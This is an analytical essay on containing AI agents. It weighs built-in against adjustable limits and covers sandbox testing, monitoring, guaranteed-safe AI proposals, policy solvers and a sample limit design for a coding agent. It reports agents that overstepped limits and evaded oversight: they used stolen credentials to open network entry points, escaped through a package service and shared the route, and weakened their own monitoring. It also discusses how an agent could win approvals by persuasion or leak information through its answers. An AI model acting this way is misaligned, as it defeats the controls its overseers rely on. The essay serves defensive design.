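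OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created new entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet. By then, the agents could change the boundary, so for them it was a configurable limit. The new controls are meant to take that ability away from the agents and from any service they might compromise.

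AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also require a specific reason for each decision to grant internet access. All these changes have drawbacks. OpenAI reports that its changes took substantial engineering work and delayed its research, and a test without internet access gives a less realistic picture of what an attacker could do.

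### Changes to the harness and monitoring

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test can fall more than 100-fold with the company's production ChatGPT harness (the software around the model) and system prompt. OpenAI's technical report describes a similar reduction with the Codex harness and calls those experiments preliminary. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt.

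A 100-fold reduction is valuable, but it does not make the unsafe state unreachable. If it applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined, and in this environment one agent could share a way out with the others. Tests of a model's full ability also usually run without such safeguards.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its three main incidents. It found that those that read recorded transcripts would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

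An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but the test continued. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Testing an invariant again

OpenAI's report concludes that security invariants need repeated checking, because staff can open a gap by mistake, or several seemingly unrelated changes can create one over days or weeks. The company therefore wants AI agents to continually attack OpenAI's own environments and check that the most important invariants still hold. In the terms used here, many of these invariants are structural relative to the agent being tested but configurable relative to the staff who maintain the system, so a new test can show whether the staff have changed something that matters.

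A simple test can find an open path. Trying to reach an outside address before each run would probably have revealed the connection at Irregular. A flaw in a permitted service is much harder to find. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent got through about 35 hours later. A tester who made the same three attempts might have concluded that the barrier worked.

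Anthropic's new practices therefore include a more demanding test before an evaluation, in which the model to be evaluated examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape. It does this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Using the same model makes the tester as capable as the agent the sandbox must contain.

Agents are also more likely to find a way out when there are more attempts. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, the chance that at least one run succeeds is about 1% with 100 runs and about 86% with 20,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that began on 8 July, so a small test beforehand could easily have missed a flaw that one of them would find.

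An environment needs to be tested again with each new model, even if the environment has not changed. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

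## Do built-in limits hold better than settings as agents become more able?

A limit that relies on agents being unable to do something can weaken as they become more able, even if nobody changes it. Structural invariants seem to avoid this problem because they leave the agent no gap to find or setting to change. A system with many settings has many places where a gap can occur, and someone always has the power to create another.

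### Many settings and many runs

The earlier calculation for wrong settings supplies the start of the argument. If a system has 200 settings and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, it probably has a gap somewhere. Agents then get many attempts to find it. If each run finds a gap with probability q, the chance that at least one of N runs succeeds has the same form:

```
P(at least one wrong setting)   = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%
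P(at least one run finds a gap) = 1 − (1 − q)^N
```

In its first count of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic found six affected runs in 141,006, which puts q at roughly 0.0043% per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one affected run is about 35% over 10,000 runs and 99% over 100,000.

These figures assume that the runs were independent, but four of the six attacked the same company because of the same coincidence of names. Counting those four as one event lowers the chance over 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%. A run is also a poor unit for measuring how hard an agent searched, because each affected run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic.

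A larger problem is that runs in the same environment share its gaps. Let g be the chance that an environment has a gap, and r the chance that a run finds the gap if there is one. Suppose g is 1% and r is 0.43%, which gives the same average rate per run as Anthropic's count:

```
10,000 runs, each in its own environment:  1 − (1 − g × r)^N    ≈ 35%
10,000 runs in one shared environment:     g × (1 − (1 − r)^N)  ≈ 1%
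```

In the shared environment, more runs cannot raise the chance of a breach above 1%, because only 1% of such environments have a gap. But if there is a gap, about 43 agents escape. OpenAI's agents similarly shared one package service.

In the shared case, a more able agent has a higher r, while g depends mostly on the people who built and configured the environment. The chance of a breach cannot exceed g, however able the agent is. The calculation alone does not favour structural limits, because the software behind them can have gaps too.

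The value of r depends on an agent's willingness to use the gap as well as its ability, so r can fall from one model to the next even as ability rises. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far this result applies to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

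### Authority over the settings

A configurable limit needs someone who can change it, which gives the agent another way around it. As with the settings files and the firewall login discussed earlier, the agent may already be able to change the limit, or it may steal that access or persuade someone who has it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring.

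A more able agent is probably better at getting harmful requests approved. If a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in 200, an agent that makes 200 such requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A more persuasive agent would need fewer requests to reach the same chance.

But vendors can change structural limits too, through updates. An administrator can keep an agent from changing an allowlist by locking it with a login that never enters the agent's environment, while an agent that maintains its own harness's source code may be able to delete a limit that no user can switch off. The argument from authority therefore applies to any limit the agent can change, whether in a settings file or in the code. Structural limits do better on average because changing them usually takes more work and more people, so someone is more likely to notice.

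### Flaws in the software that enforces the limit

Most structural limits depend on software, and AI has become good at finding flaws in software. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In response, the company isolated its own work on the model more strictly, among other measures.

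On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox relies on the kernel to isolate commands from the network, and containers rely on it to isolate programs from one another. ITPro reported OpenAI's statement that one of its security models had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Many of them probably don't let a program escape a sandbox, but one that does could defeat every sandbox built on the same kernel version.

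Finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone writes a fix and system owners install it. If researchers report 100 flaws a week and maintainers fix 60, 2,080 reported flaws will be unfixed after a year. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Cisco have started an open-source project to protect systems against flaws that have no official patch, which suggests that fixes are already falling behind.

An open network path takes almost no skill to use, so a weak agent can exploit it nearly as easily as a strong one. A flaw in isolation software may be out of reach for a weak agent and within reach for its successor. The following invented figures use the formula for a shared environment with 10,000 runs:

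| Limit | Agent | Chance of a gap (g) | Chance that a run finds it (r) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked allowlist | Less able | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Locked allowlist | More able | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Large isolation program | Less able | 50% | 0.00001% | 0.05% |
| Large isolation program | More able | 50% | 0.01% | 32% |
| Small, verified isolation program | More able | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

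With the less able agent, the large program looks a hundred times safer than the allowlist. With the more able one, it is six times worse, although nobody has changed either of them. A good record against earlier agents may therefore show only that those agents could not find the flaws. (In practice an allowlist also needs a program to enforce it, and that program's flaws add to its risk.)

Defenders can use the same AI to reduce g by finding and fixing flaws before an agent exploits them, though new code brings new flaws in a large program that keeps changing. They can also use AI to prove that a small program has no flaws of a given kind, as in the xv6 project. Defenders then don't have to keep finding those flaws before the attacker does, because the proof also rules out the ones nobody has looked for.

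### Answers that people act on

Even a perfectly isolated agent must produce some output to be useful. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because people read the answers and act on them.

An isolated agent can cause harm through its answer, a channel that the owner, unlike with a covert channel, opened on purpose. Suppose the agent writes a program and an employee runs it on a connected computer. If the program sends out the company's files, the sandbox has still worked as designed, because the invariant "nothing leaves except the answer" holds and doesn't restrict what the answer does once it is used.

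Limiting the agent's choice of answer helps somewhat. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The agent can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If several answers are acceptable, the owner can instead cap how much information the choice among them carries.

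Few everyday tasks fit the strict version, because a useful email or program could take many acceptable forms. One commenter under Ammann's essay asks what share of economically valuable work the strict version would cover. Another points out that an agent could send extra information by answering some questions faster than others, and that the number of questions also needs a limit. Twenty one-bit answers allow 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. Counting bits also does not measure harm, since a false "yes" to whether a chemical plant is safe to restart is only one bit.

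A more able agent can do more with the same permitted words. It can write a more convincing argument or hide a flaw in a program so well that a reviewer misses it. Isolation still works against such an agent, but it covers a smaller share of the risk as the agent becomes more able.

### More access for more useful agents

Owners may also remove a limit because the agent is more useful without it. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable. Somebody will ask the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and put the request in a loop. The tool is then an agent, although its maker never gave it the power to act. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so owners who insist on ordinary software would lose out to competitors.

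This argument is about incentives, and few measurements support it. It fits Anthropic's decision to let subagents start subagents and the move of Cowork's tool servers out of the virtual machine. But after the 2026 incidents, several organisations restricted access even though their models were improving. Owners seem to respond to both accidents and usefulness, usually to accidents first.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, whose proposal is covered in the next part, expect strict limits to take less work to apply once people have a good specification and methods for checking it, because both can be reused for each new AI system. That would reduce the pressure to drop a limit, but it would not help when the limit rules out the work the owner wants done.

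### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees that also cover an agent's effects on the outside world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

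In a typical design, the verifier must approve an output before it takes effect. The payment monitor described earlier works this way on a small scale, using running totals as its model of the world. Here too, the design doesn't limit how capable or how hard to understand the AI can be.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. At the top, the specification holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed. The argument that a program without a token can never reach the network comes close to this, since it requires a model of the kernel but not of the people and machines outside. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees begin at 8. Automated attacks on a system,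 such as the escape attempts Anthropic now makes before an evaluation, would rank at about 4.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n

ε = 0.01%, n = 100:     99%
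ε = 0.01%, n = 10,000:  37%
```

Guarantees therefore weaken over long periods, much as a system with more settings is more likely to have one wrong. The bound also has to hold for every action the AI might take. If engineers estimate ε from ordinary operation, a more able AI may find unusual actions for which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, which need to be more accurate when a system optimises strongly against them.

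They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But it does not follow that people could build or read such a model before the dangerous AI exists. Finally, they reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets others inspect them.

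### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that proofs work for software but doesn't expect strong guarantees about the physical world soon. NASA engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for bugs in the code, not whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

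Dickson doubts that the missing models will arrive soon. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be as hard to get, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

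Ammann replies that a model can be safe without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right every time without giving the exact value. The model may also include states that the real system cannot reach, because extra states only make the check stricter. For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and refusing to make the sequence if one could. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

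In a comment on Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, gives a simpler answer for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more practical, but it brings back the allowlist. The restriction would be structural, but safety would still depend on what the board put on the list. It also aims for less than one of the examples in the 2024 paper, in which an AI verifies that the risk from a given sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection still applies to that example.

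Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow some probability of harm. A proved upper limit of 1% is weaker than a proof that harm is impossible but stronger than an estimate of 1%, because the true probability cannot exceed the limit if the assumptions hold.

Another objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the DNA synthesiser on the bench matches the one in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic certificates with tamper-resistant hardware. This would make it harder to substitute a different machine, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever made and inspected the hardware.

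Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds adds that supporters discuss well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann partly supports this criticism by writing that the method suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Much of what people ask AI agents to do involves both chat and individual behavior.

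Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when it is wrong. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs a system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier checks only that, over the next few steps, the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If this check fails, the simpler controller takes over. This avoids having to predict the distant future, but it works only where a safe fallback exists, as it may in a power plant but does not once a file has leaked.

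### What has happened to the proposal since

Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. The programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in business and safety-critical fields behind a mathematical "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now concentrates on general tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity, and Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI. It is also funding tests of whether AI can make formally verified cyber defence practical on a large scale. The programme has thus moved towards software, where Dickson agreed that proofs work.

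World models remain the harder part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simplified version for formal checking. It cites earlier work that measures how much such simplifications differ from the original, but presents the complete system as a goal. Yu's review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of actions, and later updates can preserve them.

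Partial guarantees may therefore be more useful for now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees for just some modules of a system can leave people with less to control actively. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise list modest early targets, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

### Which properties depend on an agent's ability

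A property is insensitive to ability if the argument for it holds for every possible output of the model. If a network cable is missing, for example, no output can send data through it. But a property can be insensitive to ability without being safe. A wide-open port is nearly insensitive too, because almost any agent can use it.

| Effect of greater ability | Properties |
|---|---|
| None, if the assumptions hold | Secrets kept out of the environment; missing hardware; missing paths in a capability graph; proved properties of code |
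| Slow weakening | Isolation by a small, heavily tested program; a narrow allowlist locked outside the agent's reach; strict caps on the information in an answer |
| Fast weakening | Isolation by large, unverified software; settings the agent can change or ask people to change; human review of long answers; measured rates of good behaviour under attack |

The placings in the lower two rows are judgements, since nobody has measured how well such limits hold against increasingly able agents. A proof about the physical world is the hardest to place. Its logic does not depend on the agent's ability, but an able agent may find cases that the proof's world model left out. It could therefore belong in any of the three rows, depending on how conservative the world model is.

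Built-in limits hold better than settings when they depend on something being absent or on code small enough to verify. But a well-chosen setting that the agent cannot access may outlast a built-in limit that depends on a large, unverified program.

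## Which limits should be built in, and which should stay adjustable?

A setting that the agent cannot change can limit it effectively, but some person must still be able to change the setting, and that person may make a mistake or give in to pressure. Building the limit in avoids this risk, but also prevents people from changing it when they have a good reason. Designers have to weigh these two drawbacks for each limit separately.

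### Why some limits have to change

Users want different things from the same agent. A law firm may want it never to contact an outside site, while a travel agency needs it to contact hundreds. Some exceptions make sense only for an afternoon, as when a developer whose agent isn't allowed to delete files wants it to clear out old test results.

A limit that takes a long time to change can do harm in an emergency. During Facebook's 2021 outage, engineers found the fault quickly but were slow to restore service. Intellyx's *5 Lessons Enterprise Leaders Can Learn* quotes Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, who wrote that the company's protections against unauthorised access had slowed the recovery from "an error of our own making". He still thought the extra security was worth the delay.

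People also work around or remove limits that block too much. Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, calls one form of this "autonomy creep". A team launches an agent with tight limits, tires of the approval requests, and gradually loosens the limits until the agent has far more freedom than anyone agreed to. Agents find workarounds too. An agent barred from sending outside emails, for example, might use another tool that triggers one. Huang gives no figures for how often this happens, but Anthropic's decision to move Cowork's tool servers out of the virtual machine is an example of inconvenience ending a built-in limit.

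### The Therac-25

Designers can also remove a built-in limit that they still need. A well-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited in the 1980s. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the path of the beam, so the beam could not be allowed to fire at a patient while the turntable was in the wrong position.

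An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation whatever the computer did. Leveson and Turner explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that AECL chose not to duplicate all this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive radiation overdoses, and some died.

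AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

The last of the six accidents, in Yakima, Washington, came from a counter that was too small. While an operator set up a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to the counter, and it skipped the check on the turntable whenever the counter was zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the machine fired its full beam with the turntable still in the position for lining up the patient.

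The Therac-20's software contained the same error that caused two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but the machine's interlocks prevented any injuries. They also hid the error, which nobody recognised until after the Therac-25 accidents. This may have made the software look safer than it was when AECL reused parts of it.

The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. AECL then added an interlock on the turntable and a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. A consultant AECL hired to inspect the code found no faulty path in the functions that controlled the beam's energy and spread, but these functions were too complex for much confidence in that result. AECL therefore fitted interlocks for them that did not depend on the computer.

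The missing interlocks were one of several causes. AECL had also told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, and Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single factor. No operator could turn off the software checks by choosing a value, so the checks were not settings. In effect, AECL replaced a limit that had a small trusted computing base with one that depended on the whole control program. A designer who moves an AI agent's limit from the hardware or operating system into the harness takes a similar risk.

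Leveson and Turner also recommend recording the reason for each design decision, so that a later engineer doesn't undo it by mistake. This matters especially for a built-in limit that works, because the accidents it prevents leave no record. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

### What the choice depends on

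The choice should depend mainly on harm. The worse and more permanent the damage from a single breach would be, the stronger the case for building the limit in. Huang considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding how much freedom an agent should have. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, for example, but a leaked customer database can't be made private again. Huang also asks how many people an action affects, what it costs and whether outsiders can see it.

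A designer should then look for legitimate exceptions. If nobody can name a task that requires the agent to break the limit, building it in costs little. If such tasks are common, the comparison is roughly:

```
build the limit in if   (p − b) × H  >  n × V

p = yearly chance of a breach if the limit is a setting
b = yearly chance of a breach if the limit is built in
H = cost of one breach
n = legitimate exceptions that a built-in limit would block each year
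V = value of each exception
```

If p is 1%, b is 0.1% and a breach costs $1 million, building the limit in saves an average of $9,000 a year. If each exception is worth $300, building it in is the better choice as long as it blocks fewer than 30 exceptions a year. If a breach costs only $20,000, the saving is $180 a year, which is less than the value of one blocked exception. Nobody has reliable figures for p and b, and b can be larger than p when the built-in limit depends on a large, unverified program. But the formula shows why the same company might build in one limit and let users adjust another.

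The choice also depends on who needs to change the limit and how fast. Stopping an agent or tightening a limit is often urgent, while loosening one can usually wait, so a limit can be made easy to tighten and slow to loosen. Loosening was urgent for Facebook's engineers, however, because they needed more access to end the outage.

Finally, someone has to be able to check a built-in limit. An administrator can search an agent's environment for a password and confirm that it is absent. No such test exists for "the agent writes no harmful code", so a designer cannot build that limit in and must rely on reviewers and monitoring. AECL's consultant faced the same problem with the beam controls, and the solution was extra hardware, because a simple interlock is easier to check than complicated code.

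### Ceilings that users can only lower

Many limits can be partly fixed and partly adjustable. The owner sets a ceiling, and everyone else can choose only a stricter value. For a spending limit, the rule is:

```
limit in force = min(company's ceiling, team's value, user's value)

min($50, $20, $100) = $20
```

Neither the team nor the user can raise the limit above $50, so the ceiling is structural for both of them, though still configurable for whoever sets it. For lists of permitted sites, the equivalent is to allow only sites that appear on every list.

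In Claude Code, an organisation's settings override a developer's, but a stricter value from the developer sometimes still applies, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*. For example, if the developer or any administrator turns off the Artifact tool, no other setting can turn it back on.

When an organisation merges several sources of policy, Claude Code adds together the entries of most lists. This makes a list of forbidden tool servers stricter but a list of permitted sites looser, so a second administrator can widen network access without editing the first administrator's list. Claude Code avoids this for permitted models and tool servers by taking the whole list from the highest-ranked source.

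By default, it takes nearly all of its policy from the highest-ranked source and ignores the others without a warning, although a status command names the ones it skipped. A company that starts sending a policy from a server could therefore switch off a stricter one stored on each computer.

Anthropic has also decided how Claude Code handles invalid values. If the list of permitted tool servers is unreadable, Claude Code permits none. It ignores an invalid minimum version, because otherwise one faulty update could stop the program from starting throughout a company.

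OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that Codex users cannot override and managed defaults that they can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults the next time it starts, so an exception doesn't become permanent because a user forgot to undo it. Since most users leave defaults alone, a strict default protects many people even where the limit has to stay adjustable.

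### Making a limit slow to loosen

The security of a limit depends on who can change it. On Linux, Claude Code reads an organisation's settings from a file in a system folder that an ordinary account cannot change. But a developer with administrator rights can edit the file, and so could an agent running with those rights. A company can have its management software replace the file on a schedule, or it can send the settings from a server, in which case an edit to the local copy lasts only until the next successful download. Even then, the settings restrict only Claude Code, not other programs on the same computer. It is safer to enforce the most serious limits on a different machine from the one the agent uses.

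A rule that two people must approve a change, like Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock, also protects against an agent that persuades one of them. Huang recommends this for catastrophic actions, with either two humans or two independent agents and a human. The second approval adds little if the second approver just trusts the first. Getting two approvals also takes time, so a company might require two people to loosen a limit but let anyone tighten it.

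Exceptions can also expire. When Codex's automatic reviewer refuses an action, OpenAI lets the user override the refusal, but only for that exact action and for one retry in the same context. The reviewer sees the override and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Expiry keeps a temporary exception, such as a firewall rule, from staying in place because everyone forgot to remove it. It works less well if people need the same exception every week, because they will soon renew it without thinking.

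### Asking a solver about a policy

Some limits are too complicated for a simple minimum. A company's policy may contain hundreds of rules about who can do what, and an edit can have effects its author didn't expect. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can check the edit before anyone uses it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed the policy language Cedar with such checks in mind. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids a type of request. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permits it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* discusses an agent that can give discounts on large orders. In simplified form, the policy and a proposed change are:

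```
permit ApplyBulkDiscount
when   quantity >= 50
unless limited_edition

proposed last line:
unless limited_edition and quantity > 200
```

The new line has an extra condition, so it looks stricter. To find out, the solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. Writing q for the quantity and L for "the order contains a limited edition":

```
old policy allows:  q ≥ 50 and not L
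new policy allows:  q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

Can the new policy allow a request that the old one refuses?
Yes, if L is true and q is between 50 and 200. Example: q = 73.
```

The extra condition narrows the exception, so the policy allows more discounts. AWS's tool labels the change "More permissive". Testing only orders of 10 and 300 would have shown no difference, but the solver checks every possible order.

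An administrator can use the same question to limit what teams' policies allow. The administrator writes a broad policy, and each team writes its own policy within it. If the solver proves that the administrator's policy allows every request that the team's policy allows, the team can use its policy without further approval.

Amazon's older tool Zelkova does this for access to its cloud services. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) gives the example of a course folder that holds an exam and its answers. One policy lets everyone read the folder but denies students the answer file. Whoever wrote it was thinking about students, but it lets any stranger read the answers. Zelkova finds this mistake by comparing the policy with a stricter one that names who should have access.

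These checks are fast enough to run on every change. Zelkova resolves 99% of queries in under 160 milliseconds. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report an average of 75.1 milliseconds on their example policies for the Cedar language. They left general loops and other hard-to-analyse features out of the language so that the solver's formula would match the policy exactly.

A solver cannot check whether the ceiling itself is what the owner wanted. Errors while a policy is running are another weak point. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, such as one that refers to a missing customer detail. If that policy was meant to forbid a request, another policy may let the request through. Cedar comes with a program that catches most of these errors in advance, but policy authors have to use it.

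### An exact box or probabilistic layers?

Designers also disagree about what kind of guarantee to aim for. In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), Brooker argued for a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer of control outside the agent. People use agents for their flexibility, and a rule inside the model has to restrict that flexibility, which is hard to do with strong guarantees. Brooker therefore puts the agent in an environment that can send data only to a gateway, which decides which tools the agent has and checks each request against a Cedar policy. The single route out is built in and the policy is adjustable, but the agent can't change either.

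Brooker works at AWS, which sells such a gateway. The argument doesn't depend on that product, but it does require a complete policy. Brooker's sample policy permits refunds of less than 500 and checks each one separately, so on its own it would allow ten refunds of 499. InfoQ (August 2026) described Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules about sequences of actions. Such a rule can cap a running total, require approval before an action, or stop an agent from contacting outsiders once it has handled confidential data. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a mode that logs a new rule's decisions without enforcing them, so an owner can first see which legitimate work the rule would block.

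*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026), argues that no single layer can be enough because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. One layer checks the plan against the user's request and the home's rules, and rejects a visit during rest hours. A second checks the surroundings and blocks one room because of a medical procedure. A third monitors the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor, which a check on the plan alone could not have detected.

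Each layer has a contract, which states the probability that the layer does its job if its assumptions hold. Without assuming that failures are independent, the three probabilities give a lower bound for the whole system:

```
P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97
```

The argument about timing is convincing for robots but matters less for an agent that issues refunds, which has no movements to monitor. Bensalem and colleagues also claim that yes-or-no guarantees make no sense for a whole system, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. This claim is too broad if it covers every property, since a gateway can enforce a refund limit whatever the model responds. The researchers accept that such guarantees are preferable where achievable.

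Probabilities are also hard to obtain. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, which rules out the simplest statistical methods. A new model requires new measurements, and an attacker can choose inputs that are rare in normal use. Even a 97% bound on safe results still allows 300 unsafe ones in 10,000 tasks.

The two approaches suit different limits. Brooker's box can guarantee that an agent never pays out more than a set amount, but it can't guarantee that the agent refunds the right customer. A measured probability that the refund goes to the right customer may be the best assurance available.

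### Eight limits for a coding agent

Suppose a company of 50 developers wants an agent that edits code, installs packages and runs tests. Each agent works in a virtual machine, and a separate system releases finished software to customers. The criteria might lead to the following design:

| Limit | Form | Who can change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passwords or keys for customer systems | Built in: they never enter the virtual machine | Infrastructure team, by redesigning the system | Nobody can undo a leak, and no coding task needs them |
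| No direct internet connection | Built in: the only route leads to a gateway | Two infrastructure administrators together | A breach could expose all the company's code |
| Sites available through the gateway | Adjustable: an allowlist stored on the gateway | Two people to add a site, one to remove it; new entries expire after a week unless renewed | Projects need new packages, sometimes the same day |
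| Files the agent can change | Ceiling: only the project folder is connected | Developers can make more of it read-only | Backups make most damage reversible |
| Releasing code | Ceiling: the agent's token lets it propose changes but not merge them | Two owners of the code together | A bad release can harm customers |
| Commands that need approval | Adjustable: a list for each project | Developers | Needs differ, and the other limits contain most mistakes |
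| Spending per task | Ceiling of $50 | Developers can lower it; a team leader can raise it for one day | Losses are small and easy to measure |
| Whether the agent may run | Adjustable: a stop switch outside the virtual machine | Anyone can stop it; only the project's owner can restart it | Emergencies need a fast response |

The first two limits let the company be more relaxed about the list of commands. Some commands need no approval even without a virtual machine. OpenAI, for example, lets its own employees' agents view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permissions, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments such as virtual machines, and administrators can disable it. The company could reasonably leave this mode enabled, but a developer who runs the agent directly on a laptop should not.

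The gateway is the weakest part of the design. OpenAI's package service played a similar role in the Hugging Face incident, so the company should keep the gateway small and retest it after every change and with every new model. The agent can also still write a harmful change that a tired reviewer merges. Nothing in the table prevents this, because the company wants the agent's code and has no exact test for harm.

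Someone who works alone cannot require a second person's approval, but a delay can partly replace it. For example, a site added to the allowlist might become available only the next morning, which gives the owner time to reconsider a change made in haste or at the agent's suggestion. Changes that tighten a limit can still take effect at once.
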